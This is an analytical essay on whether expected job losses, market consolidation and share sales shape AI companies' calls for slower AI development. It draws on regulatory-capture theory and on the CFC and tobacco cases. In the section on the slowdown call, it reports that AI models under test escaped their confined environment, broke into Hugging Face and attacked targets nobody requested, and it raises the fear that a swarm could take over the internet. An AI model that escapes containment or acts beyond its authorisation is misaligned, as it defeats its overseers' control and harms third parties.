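# How expected economic disruption may shape the policy positions of AI companies

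## AI companies' policy positions and the economic explanation of them

AI companies put considerable effort into influencing government policy on AI. Some have asked for mandatory safety tests, some for aid to workers who lose their jobs, and some for federal rules that would override US state laws. A company's policy position is what it asks a government to do or not do, and the evidence for it is the company's statements, lobbying, spending and legal filings. Its stated rationale is the reason it gives in public, usually safety or the public good.

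According to the economic explanation, money also shapes these positions, because a company's owners, staff and investors stand to gain or lose from almost any law on AI. On this account, expected job losses, the prospect that a few firms will take most of the sales, and the fear of a crash all help explain what the companies ask for. The argument became very public in September 2026, when the heads of four leading developers called for slower progress on their own products and many listeners wanted to know what they would gain.

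### How the companies earn their money

Frontier developers train the most capable general AI models. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and SpaceX owns the business formerly called xAI. They sell subscriptions and charge businesses for each use of a model. They must pay to train a model before it earns revenue, so the younger companies have relied largely on investors' money. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large round in May 2021, and by February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion, according to *Two Anthropics*, a blog post on the company's finances. By September, Anthropic was expected to seek a $2 trillion valuation in a public sale of shares, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). Such a valuation depends mostly on future sales, so the owners have a stake in any policy that changes what share buyers expect.

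Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power from their data centres, so they earn more when customers use more of it, whoever made the model. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors that fill those data centres, so their income depends on how much data-centre capacity others build. Investors earn when their shares rise, but their interests differ because some own part of a frontier developer and others own start-ups that compete with it. Some companies have several of these roles. Google, for example, trains models, rents out computing power and designs chips.

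### Job losses, consolidation and financial shocks

Labour displacement is the loss of jobs or pay because AI does work that people were paid to do. It can happen without a dismissal, since the person displaced may be an applicant who was never hired. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

Market consolidation happens when a market's sales become concentrated in fewer companies. If ten firms sell bookkeeping software and two of them add an AI model so good that most customers of the other eight switch to them, the market has consolidated, even if no firm has broken a rule.

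A financial shock is a sudden fall in asset prices or credit. AI could cause one by ruining other firms' business, or AI companies' own losses could trigger one. A very mild version occurred on Monday 14 September 2026, when, as Olson reported, share prices dipped around the world while investors considered how slower AI development would affect economic growth.

Much of the expected disruption has yet to happen. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). If disruption on a national scale shapes the companies' positions, it does so mainly because they expect it.

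### The slowdown call

Pressure to slow AI development had built over the summer. In early June, Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), and in late July OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. That month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Meanwhile, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their confined environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of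 "gambling with our lives".

Four days later, on Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, so that the work of preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

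Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

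The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access an employee has, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
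3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Dario Amodei's rivals agreed with him unusually quickly. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), his essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. These were social media posts, not binding commitments, and Berkowitz noted that the four might not mean the same thing by "slow".

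On 30 November, Amodei (2026) gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic also took steps of its own, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan (Parekh, 2026). It delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on the next one. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

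### Slower development and slower deployment

The slowdown call concerns development, the making of more capable models. Deployment, the introduction of models into workplaces and products, can speed up while development stands still, since many employers have yet to make full use of models already on sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* (2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which 44% said their organisations were scaling AI across the whole enterprise.

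The difference between training and deployment matters here because people lose work through deployment. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that junior roles made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as AI agents spread through it. By August, the agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Halting the training of new models would have left all these agents running.

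Developers also earn their revenue through deployment, so a company that asks for slower deployment puts its current sales at risk. Asking for slower development doesn't threaten this year's sales, and the company might even save on training. Amodei came close to asking for slower deployment in early December. The Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓*, reported him as saying that deployment may need to slow because of the risk to jobs. In EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), the same remark reads more like a forecast that job risks may constrain the speed of deployment. A recommendation would be much better evidence of his priorities than a forecast, but it is unclear from the two reports which he meant. Both report that he opposed a pause by the US industry alone.

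### Suspicion about motives

The essay met with distrust the day it appeared. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. In a post that Berkowitz quoted, he wrote that if they did not, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Trump also resisted the slowdown, and Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, described him as lashing out at Anthropic.

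The timing of Anthropic's call for restraint added to doubts about it, because the company was preparing what many expected to be the largest share sale in history. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that Altman, by contrast, called a stock market debut "ill-advised" and gave safety work as the reason. The Korean article *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (정, 2026) casts doubt on that explanation, citing a June *New York Times* report that OpenAI had considered a delay over its valuation before the debate about pacing took off.

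People who objected to a slowdown also had stakes in the outcome. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a San Francisco conference three days after the essay to "run as fast as you can". Nvidia sells more chips when developers race. Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of the online campaign against people who warn about AI, for their own reasons. Anyone who attributes Amodei's position to his shares should be willing to attribute Huang's to Nvidia's chip sales.

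### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that money drives the companies' positions may mean quite different things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

The boldest claim is that AI companies' real motive is economic and that they use talk of danger to hide it. Trent (2026) argues along these lines in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calling "existential risk" Anthropic's marketing department and the word "frontier" a moat, meaning a barrier that keeps competitors out.

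A more moderate claim is that the companies' financial stake is one cause among several. On this view, the executives are worried, but they would ask for something else, or ask less loudly, if the policy didn't also benefit their companies financially. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation that appeared in EconoTimes, says that recent hacking incidents may have forced the companies to act, and that a slowdown might also delay harsher laws and hold back smaller rivals. Showing that a policy would benefit the companies doesn't show that the benefit influenced their position. In a post that Olson quoted, the investor Gavin Baker called Amodei surely sincere and added that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Both statements could be true even if the money had made no difference to what Amodei proposed.

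The subtlest claim is that companies choose which of their sincere concerns to lobby on according to their financial interests. Suppose an executive sincerely worries about ten things, and remedies for four of them would help the company while remedies for the other six would hurt it. If the company's lobbyists work only on the four, its demands will match its financial interests even though nobody has lied. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comes closest to this view. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but also that the plan amounts to "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic".

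The claim that AI companies' warnings are a pretext looks weak. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Alexander adds that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Both points make it hard to see how the companies could have invented the worry for commercial gain.

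None of this counts against the selection claim, which already assumes sincerity. Proof that Amodei has feared runaway AI for a decade does not explain why his company presses that fear this year, with this remedy, and does not press others. Testing the selection claim requires looking at which concerns a company neglects and whether it also presses concerns whose remedies would cost it money.

The record so far is mixed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失*, relayed a *Business Insider* report that AI executives, including Amodei and Altman, had begun to talk less about lost jobs and more about shared gains as their share sales approached. This shift fits the selection explanation. But the same article describes a new policy essay in which Amodei warned of large and lasting job losses and suggested taxing AI companies to help pay for a basic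 income. In the September essay, he listed "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI, but neither of his two reasons for slowing down concerned it. That may also reflect selection, or a recognition that slower development does little for someone whose job an existing model can do.

The November essay is some evidence against selection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm and wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more lawsuits and rules. The training delay is less clearly a sacrifice, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh.

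### Motive, risk and policy

A company's motive for holding a policy position doesn't show whether the danger it cites is real or whether the policy is good. A maker of smoke alarms may lobby for a law requiring an alarm in every bedroom purely to sell more alarms. House fires are still a real danger, and the law may be sensible, or it may require an overpriced alarm that only one firm makes.

Karpf separates the questions of motive, risk and policy better than most participants in the September argument. He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, though he thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. He also agrees that a race for market share makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to the policy. He argues that bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators working in Anthropic's offices without that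 backing would end up outmatched or looking for a job there. This objection does not depend on Amodei's motives or on how much Anthropic stands to earn, and it would lose most of its force if a government agency employed the evaluators.

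## How economic interest shapes what an industry asks of government

David Sacks has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of regulatory capture, an idea that comes from an economic theory dating from the 1970s. The theory's founders studied trucks, oil refineries and barbers to explain why a business would ask the government to regulate it, which also puzzles people about AI companies.

### Why an industry might want regulation

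The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was challenging the view that governments regulate to protect the public. A government can tax people and forbid them to do things, which no company can do alone, so an industry has reason to seek the use of that power. In Stigler's account, it offers political parties votes and resources, including campaign money, in return.

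Stigler thought an industry might want four things from government: a cash subsidy, a barrier against new competitors, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complements (butter makers want people to buy less margarine and more bread), and legally enforced prices. The drawback of cash is that it attracts newcomers who claim a share. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the oil industry just as well. But existing refiners would have had to split the cash with every new refiner. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

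In his account, voters tolerate this because each of them loses too little to bother finding out about it. A quota that costs a household a few dollars a year may be worth millions to a refiner, so only the refiner will hire a lobbyist over it.

Stigler's best evidence came from state limits on truck weight. By the early 1930s every US state had them, and railroads wanted them low because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farms had many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel ones. The limits therefore reflected economic interests, but they also reflected road quality, which Stigler included to capture the public's worry about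 damage to highways. His other test, on how early states licensed barbers, lawyers and other occupations, gave weaker results, which he conceded were not robust. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get from government. When the government allocated the oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Outsiders also gain influence over a decision once it becomes political. A leading AI developer that invites regulation takes the same risk, since legislators may write a rule that favours its smaller rivals.

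Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, turned these limits into a model in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In it, a politician sets a price p to maximise political support, M(p, π), which falls as consumers pay more and rises with the industry's profit, π. Profit itself depends on the price. At the politician's best choice, the support gained from a little more profit just equals the support lost from a slightly higher price:

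M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p

Here M_π is the support that an extra dollar of profit brings, and M_p, a negative number, is the change in support when the price rises by a dollar. The right-hand side is therefore positive, so profit must still be rising with price at the price the politician chooses. A monopolist would keep raising the price until profit stopped rising. The industry therefore gains less than it would if it set the price itself, and the more strongly consumers object to higher prices, the less it gains.

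Peltzman moved further from Stigler's absolute version in later work. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he pointed out that even rules that improve health or safety can hold back competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and many small banks disappeared under the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms. Showing that a safety rule favours big companies therefore doesn't show that it fails to make people safer.

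Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. Later scholars have asked for more proof than usually accompanies a claim of capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), reserve the term for regulation that industry has deliberately and repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards its own. By that standard, an analyst must explain what the public interest required, then show that the rules departed from it and that the industry caused the departure. Nobody can yet show such a departure in a law that Congress has not passed, so the charge against Amodei's plan is a prediction.

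### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory explains little about people who support a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) includes them as the Baptists of its title. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency. In 1976 he had joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules he was reviewing, and that some feared he would get rid of them.

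His explanation uses the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, which the bootleggers could hardly have done.

The bootleggers and Baptists need not meet or even like each other, and the Baptists are sincere. Applied to AI, the theory casts developers as the bootleggers and the researchers and campaigners who fear catastrophe as the Baptists. But a company such as Anthropic employs many people who joined because of that fear. Someone who is both bootlegger and Baptist is hard to place in Yandle's theory, and most of the argument about Amodei concerns a person of roughly that kind. The theory also leaves open how much harm drinking or, by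 analogy, AI does. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) calls it a "perhaps novel but crude theory" of supply and demand for regulation, and it is better at predicting which coalitions will win than at showing what any member believes.

### Mild rules to head off harsh ones

An industry that would prefer no regulation may still regulate itself if it expects stricter rules otherwise. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as deterrence. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so the public will do it only if the law would improve matters enough to justify the effort. Companies can restrain themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

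Suppose an industry does $100 million of harm a year. A strict law would cut this to $20 million, but getting it passed would cost the public $50 million. The public will campaign for the law, because $70 million in harm and campaign costs is better than $100 million in harm. If the industry voluntarily cuts the harm to $65 million, the public is better off not campaigning. The industry then removes only $35 million of harm, instead of the $80 million the law would have required. The public is also $5 million better off than if it had campaigned for the law, because it avoids the campaign costs.

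This view of voluntary restraint is more generous than the usual complaint that it is window dressing, but it depends on the restraint being real. If the industry only announces the cut, or reverses it once public attention has moved on, people have given up their law for nothing. Maxwell and his co-authors also found in US data that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more in states where the threat of regulation was growing, which they measured by the growth in membership of conservation groups. This measure is rough, since a state whose residents are joining such groups may differ in other ways that also affect pollution.

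Companies can also lobby to forestall regulation. A company that expects a strict law may campaign for a milder one, or for a national rule that replaces several harsher local ones. Such a company does support regulation, though it also wants to be regulated less.

### Why a company's support may reveal nothing about its motives

A simple formula helps to separate what these theories claim from what anyone can observe. Suppose a company chooses its policy position, x, to make the following sum as large as possible:

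U(x) = E[π(x)] + w × E[H(x)]

E[π(x)] is the profit the company expects if it takes position x, including later profit from a better reputation or from preventing a law. E[H(x)] is the harm to other people, in dollars, that it expects the position to prevent. The weight, w, measures how much the company cares about that harm. At w = 0 it cares only about profit, and at w = 1 it would give up a dollar of profit to spare other people a dollar of harm.

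Now suppose the company expects a testing law to add $2 billion to its profit, because customers will trust its products more, and to prevent $10 billion of harm. It would support the law at any value of w from 0 to 1, because the law both raises profit and reduces harm. Its endorsement is therefore the same whatever the value of w, which is called observational equivalence. An analyst who saw a 30% chance that the company cared only about profit should keep that estimate after the company endorses the law.

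If the same law would cost the company $1 billion, its support would show that w, the weight it gives to avoided harm relative to its own profit, is above 0.1. At any lower weight, the $10 billion of avoided harm would not make up for the lost profit. A company's position on a law is therefore evidence of its motives when safety and profit conflict.

Profit can shape the details of what a company lobbies for even when the company gives safety a heavy weight. If two versions of a law would each avoid $10 billion of harm, and one earns the company $2 billion while the other costs it $1 billion, the company will lobby for the first whatever the value of w. Karpf complains that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic. If that is true, it is as consistent with a sincere concern for safety as with insincerity.

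The harm in the formula is also the company's own estimate, so a company that opposes a safety law may care a great deal about harm but think the danger is small. Outsiders also have trouble estimating the profit term, because the same conduct can raise profits in several ways. Innes and Sam (2008) list motives from the research literature for why companies cut pollution voluntarily. The cuts may deter environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards, or they may spur tighter standards that burden the company's rivals (economists call this raising rivals' costs). They may also prevent lawsuits and boycotts, or bring fewer inspections. A company that wants to prevent stricter standards and one that wants to bring them about may therefore both start by polluting less.

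### How interest works without deceit

An industry can ask for policies that serve its interests without anyone lying. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which pairs of people read the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and tried to agree on a settlement, one playing the injured rider and the other the driver. Among pairs who knew their roles before they read the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their side affected how people read the same evidence even though failing to agree cost them money, an effect psychologists call motivated reasoning.

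An executive with shares in an AI company has a far larger stake than a volunteer in an experiment, and that stake can bias how the executive reads the evidence for years. But motivated reasoning explains some beliefs better than others. It explains AI company leaders' fear poorly because, as Scott Alexander points out, they gave their warnings before they had companies. It better explains the beliefs they formed later, such as which remedy is practical or whether the world is safer with their own company in the lead.

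Hiring can produce a similar result without changing anyone's mind. A company recruits policy staff who broadly agree with it, and people who come to disagree strongly tend to leave, as Jacob Coxon did in September. Those who stay may write exactly what they believe, but the company still decides which of their proposals to fund, and staff can usually guess which ones it would rather not publish.

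Investors also help select who runs AI companies. They can fund someone who believes the safest course is to build the most advanced models and study them, but someone equally sincere who believes nobody should build them has nothing to sell and will not be running a frontier developer. The heads of these companies would therefore mostly hold beliefs compatible with running one, even if money had never influenced what any of them believed.

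### Must a frontier developer maximise profit?

Some critics take the point about investors much further. They argue that only large technology companies and big investors can pay to train a frontier model, and that these funders will not risk billions on a developer that might refuse to sell the result. A developer that puts safety first must therefore act as if it put profit first, or lose its place to a competitor willing to do so. If the critics are right, the founders' values hardly matter, and w is effectively zero for every company still at the frontier.

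OpenAI's history is the best evidence for the claim. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and in 2019 added a subsidiary that could pay investors a capped return. The non-profit's board kept control, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had expected to sell shares in a deal that the crisis put in doubt. Altman returned within five days. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, later made part of its funding conditional on a restructuring. In 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on returns and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board.

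Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its early days. In 2023 it described a trust, run by people with no shares in the company, that would gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. The company has stayed at the frontier with this structure, which suggests that investors don't avoid every company with unusual governance. Its example is weaker evidence that such governance changes decisions, because the public has not seen the trust overrule investors when doing so would cost them a lot of money.

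Some AI developers near the frontier are not controlled by outside investors. The founders of Google and Meta hold special shares that give them a majority of votes, so other shareholders cannot force them to maximise profit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used money from its founder's hedge fund to make the models that startled its American competitors in early 2025. These examples do not show that the people in charge used their freedom to put safety ahead of profit.

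The critics' argument also overlooks a point Armen Alchian made in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), that a firm can survive competition by making a profit, even if it isn't the largest possible profit. A young AI developer can survive even losses for as long as investors believe in its future. A company with rapidly growing sales may have quite a lot of room to spend on safety or to accept a costly law. For example, investors did not punish Anthropic for its training delay, though they may have expected some benefit from it.

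A developer must keep the confidence of the people who pay for its computers, and OpenAI's case shows what can happen when a board loses that confidence. This constraint probably rules out positions that would end the business, but it leaves a good deal of choice among the rest and doesn't show that every developer has w = 0.

### DuPont and the limits on CFCs

The chemical company DuPont is a common example of industry reversing its position on regulation. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with about a quarter of global capacity.

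DuPont resisted regulation at first. In a 1975 newspaper advertisement, it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish", according to the Greenpeace campaign paper *Du Pont*. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance against them. The threat of regulation soon faded, and the company did less research on substitutes.

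British scientists found the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it now supported an international agreement to limit worldwide CFC emissions. The company still denied any immediate danger and said it supported a limit because of scientific uncertainty about a safe rate of growth. It added that alternatives could be on sale in volume in about five years "if the necessary incentives were provided". A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production. In March 1988, less than a week after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

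*There's Money in the Air* (James Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains the change largely by profit. After the US banned CFCs in most spray cans, American producers had too many factories, and for more than a decade CFC prices rose no faster than inflation. Substitutes were harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and producers expected to sell them at five to ten times the price of CFCs. Customers would not pay that while CFCs remained available, so producers needed a law to create the market. The article also finds some forestalling, since DuPont expected strict rules at home and preferred a weaker international treaty that would also bind its European competitors.

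DuPont's conduct supports this. According to Dialogue Earth, the company patented a way of making the leading substitute in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market".

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejects the popular story that DuPont had its substitutes ready and then asked for a law. In a reply published in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says that DuPont and other American companies had endorsed something like a freeze on emissions and "screamed bloody murder" when the negotiators moved to a 50% cut. In his account, the crucial technical advances came after the treaty and because of it. Parson traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 journal article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's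 British competitor. James Maxwell appears to be one of its two authors, since his 1997 article cites his own paper on the British response from the same journal and year.

Later evidence supports Parson on the timing. When DuPont announced its phase-out, company officials said that alternatives for key uses were at least five years away (Los Angeles Times, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, 1988). Dugoua (2021) used scientific articles and US patents to measure the treaty's effect on research into 14 candidate substitutes. Her more cautious estimates are increases of about 135% in patents and 180% in articles. She also considered whether companies had been hiding finished substitutes, and argued that this would have caused a single jump in patents right after the agreement.

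But Parson's evidence does not rule out a profit motive. A company can expect to win a future market before it has the product, and Maxwell and Briscoe claim only that DuPont had identified promising chemicals and trusted its laboratories to develop them into products. They also report that DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. It welcomed a limit but protested against one that took effect quickly, as a company with that plan would.

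DuPont's later moves are just as hard to interpret. In January 1990 it told Congress that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reports that in October 1991 the company adopted 1996 as its own deadline for CFCs, citing new findings that ozone loss was speeding up. DuPont may have changed its position because the science had become more alarming in those 21 months, or because it had put more money into substitutes and would lose less by an early end to CFCs.

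DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits that producers stood to make as CFCs became scarce. It also limited HCFCs, less harmful substitutes that DuPont had planned to use to meet up to 40% of future demand. Electronics manufacturers, among DuPont's most profitable customers, began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or redesigned their processes to need no cleaning. This fits well with Stigler's warning that politics gives outsiders a say in an industry's affairs.

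The policy was good anyway. The treaty has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The ozone hole still varies with the weather. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reports that at its worst in 2025, the amount of missing ozone was more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News (2026). NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the greater loss in 2026 to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

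DuPont's interests had a more harmful effect on its advice about the details of regulation. It argued for a slow timetable and for keeping HCFCs, and if legislators had simply accepted this advice, they would have left more chlorine in the atmosphere. Some of the substitutes for CFCs also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

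Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, also opposed regulation at first. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes, and the tobacco companies fought it in court. They won in March 2000, when the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never given the FDA that power. Philip Morris then asked Congress to grant it. After years of negotiation, in which the company and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids backed the same bill, President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 22 June 2009.

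The law restricted advertising, banned fruit and candy flavours in cigarettes, and required FDA authorisation for new tobacco products. It did not let the agency ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero. Philip Morris's main competitors, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and critics nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. They argued that Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes, would lose least from limits on advertising and new products because it already had the best-known brand.

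Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, so there is better evidence of motive in this case than in most. In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone used these documents to show that Philip Morris saw regulation as one way to repair its terrible public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. The company hoped to look like a responsible maker of a risky product and to improve its position in court. It may also have welcomed protection from competitors, but legitimacy features more prominently in the documents.

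Philip Morris's gain from the law is difficult to measure. Marlboro had a little over 40% of the US cigarette market before the law and about the same share a decade later. A law that froze the market would produce that result, but brand loyalty might too. When Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued over the marketing restrictions in August 2009, Philip Morris did not join the case, which suggests that it could tolerate the restrictions.

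The health benefits are less clear than those of the Montreal Protocol. Courtemanche, Palmer and Pesko (2017), in *Influence of the Flavored Cigarette Ban on Adolescent Tobacco Use*, estimated that the ban on flavours made teenagers about 17% less likely to smoke cigarettes. They also found signs that some had switched to menthol cigarettes, cigars and pipes. Smoking among adults fell by almost half between 2009 and the early 2020s, but it had been falling for decades, and taxes and e-cigarettes also played a part.

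The clearest concession in the compromise was the exemption for menthol. Congress banned flavours that hardly anyone bought but left menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of cigarette sales, to the FDA. The agency proposed a ban in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Public health groups had disagreed over whether to accept such terms. Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids thought a flawed law with the FDA in charge was much better than none, while Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher at Boston University, argued that it would protect Philip Morris and give cigarettes a government seal of approval. Both knew that the company supported the bill for its own reasons, but they disagreed about what Congress would have passed without the company's support.

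## Expected job losses and the threat of public anger

Philip Morris sought regulation partly because its terrible reputation was costing it money. Some critics, and a few AI executives, describe a similar pressure on AI companies. They argue that the companies' forecasts that AI will take people's jobs help turn voters against AI, which makes harsh laws and taxes more likely, so the companies change what they say and what they ask for. This explanation holds only if each step does, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

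### What executives forecast

Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast in May 2025, when he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He wanted companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the prospect. He repeated the jobs forecast in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where, as Lichtenberg reports, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

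His emphasis has shifted since then. In May 2026 he invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that making something cheaper can increase total demand for it. If AI did 90% of a job, he said, workers would spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. A month later he was warning again, suggesting that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

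Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted an even faster change, with AI automating most white-collar tasks within a year to 18 months, according to *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026). By contrast, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". It also notes that Sam Altman had expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told CNN in June 2025 that he worried less about job losses than about bad actors misusing AI.

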